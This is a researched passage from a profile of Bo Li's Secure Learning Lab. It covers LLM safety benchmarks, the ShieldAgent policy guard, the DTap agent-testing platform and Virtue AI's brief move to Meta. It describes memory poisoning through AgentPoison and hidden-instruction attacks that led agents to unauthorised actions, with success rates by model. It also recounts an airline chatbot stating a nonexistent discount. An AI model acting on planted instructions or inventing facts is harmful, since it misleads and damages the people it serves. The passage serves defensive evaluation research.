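They listed other limitations themselves. OpenAI had not published its training data, so they had to guess which texts would be unfamiliar to the models. Judgements about toxicity and fairness are partly subjective. A developer could also train a model on the published prompts to pass the test, so the team planned to keep newly generated prompts private. *From Interpretability to Control* criticises such benchmarks for capturing a model's trustworthiness only at a single point in time. The 2023 team had acknowledged this limitation and released their toolkit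 so that others could test newer models.

The Secure Learning Lab's Hugging Face page has a public LLM Safety Leaderboard, dated November 2024, where people can submit results. *MMDT* (2025) extended the approach to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It found significant weaknesses in the models from every perspective it tested, and no model did best on all of them.

### Guarding an agent

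A hostile instruction can make a chatbot produce bad text, but it can make an agent with access to e-mail or files do damage directly. AgentPoison (2024), by Li and her co-authors, showed that an attacker can steer an agent's decisions by planting misleading examples in its memory or knowledge base.

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, built a defence: a second agent that checks each action of the first against written policies. Such policies usually come as long documents in ordinary language, so the system prepares them in advance:

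1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracts individual policies from documents such as the EU's AI Act or a company handbook, and translates them into logical rules about yes-or-no facts.
2. GPT-4o then splits vague rules into ones that a program can check, and merges duplicates. Human experts can correct the result.
3. A program groups the rules by action, so that a check on a purchase does not involve the rules on deleting data.
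4. The system learns a weight for each rule from examples of safe and unsafe actions.

When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and establishes the facts, for instance by searching the record of what the agent has seen and done. It then compares taking the action with not taking it, and allows the action if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

The probabilities come from the total weight of the rules that each choice satisfies, as in the lab's 2021 road-sign system. Suppose an agent is about to delete a customer's record, and a rule with a weight of 2 requires the customer's consent. Without consent, deleting scores 0 and not deleting scores 2, which gives probabilities of about 12% and 88%. The difference, −0.76, is below an ε of −0.1, so ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. With consent, both choices satisfy the rule, so the difference is 0 and the deletion goes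 ahead. Chen and colleagues used weights because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute would cause too many false alarms.

To test ShieldAgent, Chen and colleagues wrote 960 instructions for a web agent and attacked the agent, partly with AgentPoison, to collect 3,110 unsafe runs. ShieldAgent judged 90.4% of runs correctly when the attack came through the agent's internals and 91.7% when it came through a web page. GuardAgent, an earlier system that relies more on a language model's own knowledge, judged 81.4% and 84.8% correctly, raised more than twice as many false alarms, and took nearly twice as long. In the abstract, they reported an average gain of 11.3%, but ShieldAgent's lead over GuardAgent in these results averages about 8 percentage points.

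They also ran the guards alongside a working agent, which could change its actions after a warning. The table shows how often the agent followed the policies in the tasks it completed.

| Web environment | Agent alone | With GuardAgent | With ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |
| Content management | 53.2% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Reddit | 45.9% | 54.8% | 60.2% |
| GitLab (software projects) | 22.8% | 36.1% | 50.7% |
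| Maps | 67.9% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| SuiteCRM (customer records) | 36.0% | 40.6% | 55.9% |

ShieldAgent helped in every environment, but the agent still broke a policy in about half of the GitLab tasks it completed. This is much less reassuring than ShieldAgent's 90% accuracy on recorded runs. The attacks also targeted the web agent, not its guard, so an attacker who knew about ShieldAgent might succeed more often.

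### A simulated office

Li also has a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, to build a virtual environment for automatically testing AI systems and agents, and to study how much access to a model an evaluator needs. The project probably produced the platform that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) released in May with *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. The platform fits the grant's description, and they thank Schmidt Sciences.

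DTap contains working copies of more than 50 services and systems, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, in which an agent can make mistakes without harming anyone. After each attack, a program checks what happened, such as whether an unauthorised payment went through. This is more reliable than asking a language model to judge the agent's behaviour. The platform includes 2,806 ordinary tasks and 3,876 attacks. Building it took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours and $120,000 in fees for running models. Those fees were about $9,500 for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tests in DecodingTrust.

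Chen and colleagues used two threat models. In one, an honest user gives the agent a task and an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads or uses. In the other, the user is the attacker. The table gives results for six of the eight combinations of model and agent software they tested.

| Agent software | Model | Outsider's attacks that succeeded | User's attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
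|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini-3-Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet-4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |

The team called Claude Code the most robust under both threat models, but OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 resisted outsiders better. GPT-5.2 was considerably safer in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own software, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the software around a model often matters more than the model. They may be right, but they had tuned the attacks against an earlier GPT model running in OpenAI's software and kept only those that worked, so agents resembling that one may look worse than they are. For the same reason, the percentages do not show how often a typical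 attack would succeed.

### Break or continuation?

The lab kept much of its method when it turned to language models and agents. Its members still specify the attacker before they test a system, and they have extended their work on poisoning from training data to an agent's memory. ShieldAgent reuses the idea that weighted rules can correct a network's errors.

The lab also went on proving things. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, studied language models that look up relevant documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. They define risk as a number between 0 and 1, such as how far the wording of an answer falls short of a reference answer, and measure its average on a set of sample questions. That average might be low by luck, so they calculate a somewhat higher figure, α, for which

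P(risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the chance of error that the user will accept. With 1,000 sample questions, an average risk of 0.20 and a δ of 0.1, α is about 0.22. In experiments on four datasets, the bound held and was close to the measured risk.

This guarantee is weaker than the lab's certificates for individual images. C-RAG bounds only the average risk over questions that resemble the samples or differ from them by a limited amount, so any single answer may still be badly wrong. Kang and colleagues also proved that retrieval lowers the bound under certain conditions, but their proof assumes a one-layer network, which is far simpler than the language models people use.

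The turn to language models can be seen as a break from the lab's earlier work because it changed the kind of results the lab produces. TSS and CARE produced proofs and reported how many images the proofs covered. DecodingTrust and DTap produce scores, and a model with a good score may still fail against a new attack, which is the problem certified defences were meant to avoid.

The shift is understandable. Researchers can measure how much an image has been altered, and people can usually agree on whether it still shows a stop sign. There is no obvious equivalent measure for a hostile instruction, and no theorem can settle whether a reply is offensive. Three of DecodingTrust's eight perspectives still concern robustness, and Li had worked on privacy since her doctorate, but toxicity, stereotypes and machine ethics brought in harms that depend much more on human judgement.

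On balance, the lab kept posing problems in the same way but gave up much of its ambition to solve them by proof. The shift was gradual. Adversarial GLUE came out before CARE, and C-RAG after DecodingTrust.

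## Students, Virtue AI and the move to Meta

Linyi Li, who jointly led the work on certifying images against rotation and blur, also moved from proofs towards language models. Linyi Li was a doctoral student at Illinois from August 2018 to August 2023, according to a CV last updated in December 2024. Bo Li joined the faculty in 2018, so Linyi Li was presumably one of her first doctoral students there. Bo Li and Tao Xie supervised the doctorate together, and Xie also wrote papers on software engineering with Linyi Li.

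Linyi Li's thesis was called *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*. Bo Li co-authored 22 of the 31 papers on Linyi Li's CV, some of which extend certification to programs that learn by trial and error or interpret three-dimensional scans. In autumn 2021, when the lab was already adding logical rules to its classifiers, Linyi Li helped design a new graduate course at Illinois called "Logic and AI".

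One of the lab's prizes was for α-β-CROWN, the program that won the 2022 verification competition. According to the CV, the program came from a larger team than Bo Li's group, and Linyi Li was a key contributor. The accompanying paper has eight authors, including both Lis, and three of the others share lead authorship.

After the doctorate, Linyi Li spent a year at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, working on training data and evaluation for language models, then became an assistant professor at Simon Fraser University in Canada in August 2024. Linyi Li's Simon Fraser University page still lists trustworthy machine learning as a research interest, alongside language models and software engineering.

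### Interns, students and collaborators

At Illinois, Linyi Li had also helped to supervise four undergraduate research interns. Two of them went on to doctorates at the same university.

| Intern | Period | Subject of the research | Position given in the 2024 CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiawei Zhang | August 2020 to February 2021 | Attacking a network without seeing inside it | Doctoral student at Illinois |
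| Wenda Chu | November 2021 to February 2022 | Certifying models that read three-dimensional scans | Doctoral student at Caltech |
| Mintong Kang | November 2021 to May 2022 | Certifying that a model is fair | Doctoral student at Illinois |
| Chenhui Zhang | December 2021 to May 2022 | Certified robustness for groups of networks | Doctoral student at MIT |

The two who stayed soon led their own projects. Jiawei Zhang was first author of CARE, the certified classifier with logical rules. Kang was first author of C-RAG and a co-author of ShieldAgent.

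The Secure Learning Lab also congratulates Boxin Wang and Mantas Mazeika in the news items on its page. Wang, who led Adversarial GLUE and DecodingTrust, received the Yunni & Maxine Pao Memorial Fellowship in March 2021. Mazeika, who co-wrote DecodingTrust, received a fellowship from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that June. The inclusion of both awards in the group's news suggests that the two were Li's students, but the page does not describe their roles. Zhuolin Yang co-led the lab's early attempt to certify a classifier together with its logical rules, as well as two papers about groups of networks.

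Collaborators such as Maurice Weber of ETH Zürich also led well-known projects. Chulin Xie and Chejian Xu began working with Li while at another university, and both later appeared on the lab's Hugging Face page.

The lab's Hugging Face page is a poor guide to who belonged to the lab. It lists 17 accounts without giving anyone's role. It includes Chenhui Zhang, who went to MIT after a six-month internship, but not Linyi Li. About half the people listed co-wrote DecodingTrust, so the list probably reflects who needed access to the shared data and leaderboards.

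### Illinois and Chicago

Li's own position is also unclear, because two universities list her as faculty. Her personal page is hosted on an Illinois server but describes her as an associate professor of computer science at the University of Chicago. The only Illinois roles it mentions are an advisory board seat and several affiliations with research centres. Its newest items are dated August 2023, but one reports the NeurIPS prize for DecodingTrust, which the conference awarded that December, so the page must have changed after August.

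The University of Chicago gives Li a slightly different title, research associate professor, in its computer science department and its Data Science Institute. At American universities, "research" in a professor's title usually means that the post is outside the tenure track. The undated Chicago page mentions an award that she won in June 2022, so it was written then or later. It also mentions her Illinois appointment, with no indication that she left.

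Illinois also lists her as an associate professor. Illinois Experts, the university's research directory, lists her in the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science, which took that name in 2024, and in three other units. An undated page from the Illinois quantum information centre, which carries news from February 2022, gives her title as Abbasi Associate Professor.

Li most likely took the Chicago post while keeping the one at Illinois. The start date of the Chicago appointment does not appear on any of these pages. Her company still associated her with Illinois in April 2025, when it announced that experts "from Stanford, Berkeley, and Illinois" had joined forces.

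### Virtue AI

That company was Virtue AI. Lightspeed's *Virtue AI*, a page by one of its investors, dates the founding to 2024 and names four founders. Li was chief executive, Carlos Guestrin was chief scientist, and Sanmi Koyejo was chief responsible AI officer. Dawn Song, Li's former mentor at Berkeley, sat on the board. Song and Koyejo had worked with Li on DecodingTrust.

According to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025), Virtue AI's founders had seen preventable failures in AI products already in use. In one case, an Air Canada chatbot told a customer about a bereavement discount that did not exist, and the airline had to honour it. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, so Virtue AI was taking on a wider problem than the deliberate attacks Li had begun with.

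In April 2025 Virtue AI announced that it had raised $30 million, in a round led by Lightspeed and Walden Catalyst Ventures. It had 20 staff, and Li hoped to have around 50 by the end of the year. Its customers included Uber, the software company Glean (another Lightspeed investment) and several of the laboratories that build the most advanced models. It sold three products:

- VirtueRed was an automatic red-teaming service. It tested a customer's AI system for more than 320 kinds of risk, including false answers, privacy leaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the system will read.
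- VirtueGuard was a set of models that blocked outputs that broke a customer's policies or government rules. It covered text, images, audio, video and code.
- VirtueAgent interpreted a company's policies and the relevant regulations, and protected agents as they worked.

Virtue AI said in its announcement that the technology "builds directly" on research that the US National Security Agency had recognised, including an award-winning paper by the founders on several weaknesses of foundation models. It did not name the paper, but the description fits DecodingTrust. VirtueRed does for paying customers roughly what DecodingTrust did for GPT-4. VirtueAgent has much in common with ShieldAgent, from the same year, since both use written policies to supervise an agent. The company did not explain these connections in the announcement, so it is unclear how much of the lab's code or exact methods it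 used.

Virtue AI's claims for its products are harder to assess than the lab's results. The company said that its products outperformed the alternatives "by orders of magnitude", and that VirtueGuard ran more than 30 times faster and performed 40 to 50% better. Only the speed figure comes close to the broader claim, and the announcement doesn't name the competing products or the tests. ShieldAgent's published results include the name of the competing system and the number of mistakes each system made.

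Selling to companies also changed what Li had to measure. Leiphone's *为什么是 Virtue AI？* ("Why Virtue AI?"), a Chinese trade-press article from July 2026, describes customers who cared less about benchmark scores than about whether they could use a system safely. A bank, for example, had to satisfy its regulator, and a product manager had to weigh the risks against a launch date. Virtue AI therefore tracked not only the share of attacks it stopped but also false alarms, delays and the time a customer needed to launch.

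Agents made the work harder because a series of harmless-looking steps can do damage. An agent might read a file, write some code and change a setting, each for a good reason, and still expose private data. A filter that examines one message at a time would miss this. Virtue AI's later agent products followed the whole sequence, including the tools the agent called, what it kept in memory and its network connections. Leiphone compares an agent to a "digital employee" that a company has to give limited permissions, supervise and eventually remove from its systems.

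### Three months at Meta

Meta was one of the customers. By Leiphone's account, the relationship began as a partnership and grew closer after Meta had used the products for a while. Meta was developing personalised agents that would learn users' preferences and carry out tasks for them, and it wanted people who knew how to secure such agents. Li's page also lists an earlier connection, a Facebook research award from August 2021, shortly before the company renamed itself Meta.

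In June 2026 Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI division, hired Li, Song, Koyejo and other Virtue AI staff. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* drew on an internal post at Meta. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the division, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's fundamental research lab, FAIR. Axios did not list Guestrin among the hires. Song became a vice president of AI research, according to *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet Synced.

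Axios described the deal as hiring a team instead of a whole company, on terms that Meta had not disclosed. Leiphone called it an acquisition but said it was closer in form to the team acquisitions common in Silicon Valley, in which the buyer mainly wants the staff. Axios's wording is safer, because neither article reports that Meta bought the company's shares or products.

Leiphone also reported the team's reasons and worries, in an article so sympathetic that it is best read as the team's side of the story. Other companies had shown interest, but the team thought Meta's plans for agents best suited its experience. It worried about keeping its freedom to do research, staying together and looking after existing customers. It also wanted to know whether it would have a say over Meta's core systems or be sidelined. The worry about staying together was reasonable, since Koyejo was to report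 to a different executive from Li and Song.

The main argument for the move was scale. Leiphone presented it as a chance to put two years of security work into products with billions of users. Meta wrote in an internal post that keeping such systems "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" was foundational to what it was building. Synced added that Meta wanted to keep releasing open models and so had to convince regulators and the public that its models could resist misuse.

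Another argument for the move is that Li's group had concluded in May 2026 that the software around a model often matters more to an agent's safety than the model itself. An academic can test that software and publish the results, but only the company can change it. If the conclusion is right, Li could have improved agent safety inside Meta in ways she could not from Illinois.

With the move to Meta, other companies and the public may lose an independent evaluator. Leiphone's article, though enthusiastic, supports part of this concern. It argues that internal red teams should work alongside developers all the time, but that outside teams bring an independent view and find blind spots before a release. Virtue AI had been such an outside team. It had worked with NIST, the US government's standards institute, and with Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete directly with Meta. The lab's latest tests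 had also ranked agents built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A Meta employee who published a similar ranking would be judging her employer's rivals, and readers would have good reason to ask whether Meta had approved the results.

Li was not fully independent before June 2026. Technology companies had funded some of her research, Microsoft staff had co-written some of it, and Virtue AI earned money from the kind of laboratory whose models she tested. But a professor with a company grant, unlike most employees, can normally publish an embarrassing result without asking the company first. The objection seems stronger than the argument from scale unless Meta gives its new staff real influence, and outsiders have little way to check whether it does.

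The arrangement ended before either argument could be tested. On 2 October 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, blamed clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". Stone added that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on AI safety, alignment and the risks of the most advanced models.

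"Clashing work styles" could mean many things, and Stone's explanation is only Meta's version. It does not connect the clash with the team's earlier worries about research freedom and influence. The next day, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (Jeon, 2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, named Li, Song and Koyejo among the people Meta had hired in June. Stone spoke of the Virtue AI hires as a group, so Li has presumably left Meta along with the others. Jeon also noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would rather let developers set their own pace than have regulators set it. Under such an arrangement, the public would depend even more on evaluators who do not work for the developers.

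Li's group was active until at least May 2026, when it released its simulated office for testing agents. The Illinois and Chicago pages list her as a faculty member and mention neither Meta nor a leave of absence. They also do not show who supervised her doctoral students while she worked at Meta, or whether she has returned to full-time work with the lab. News reports on the October departures give no new post for her.
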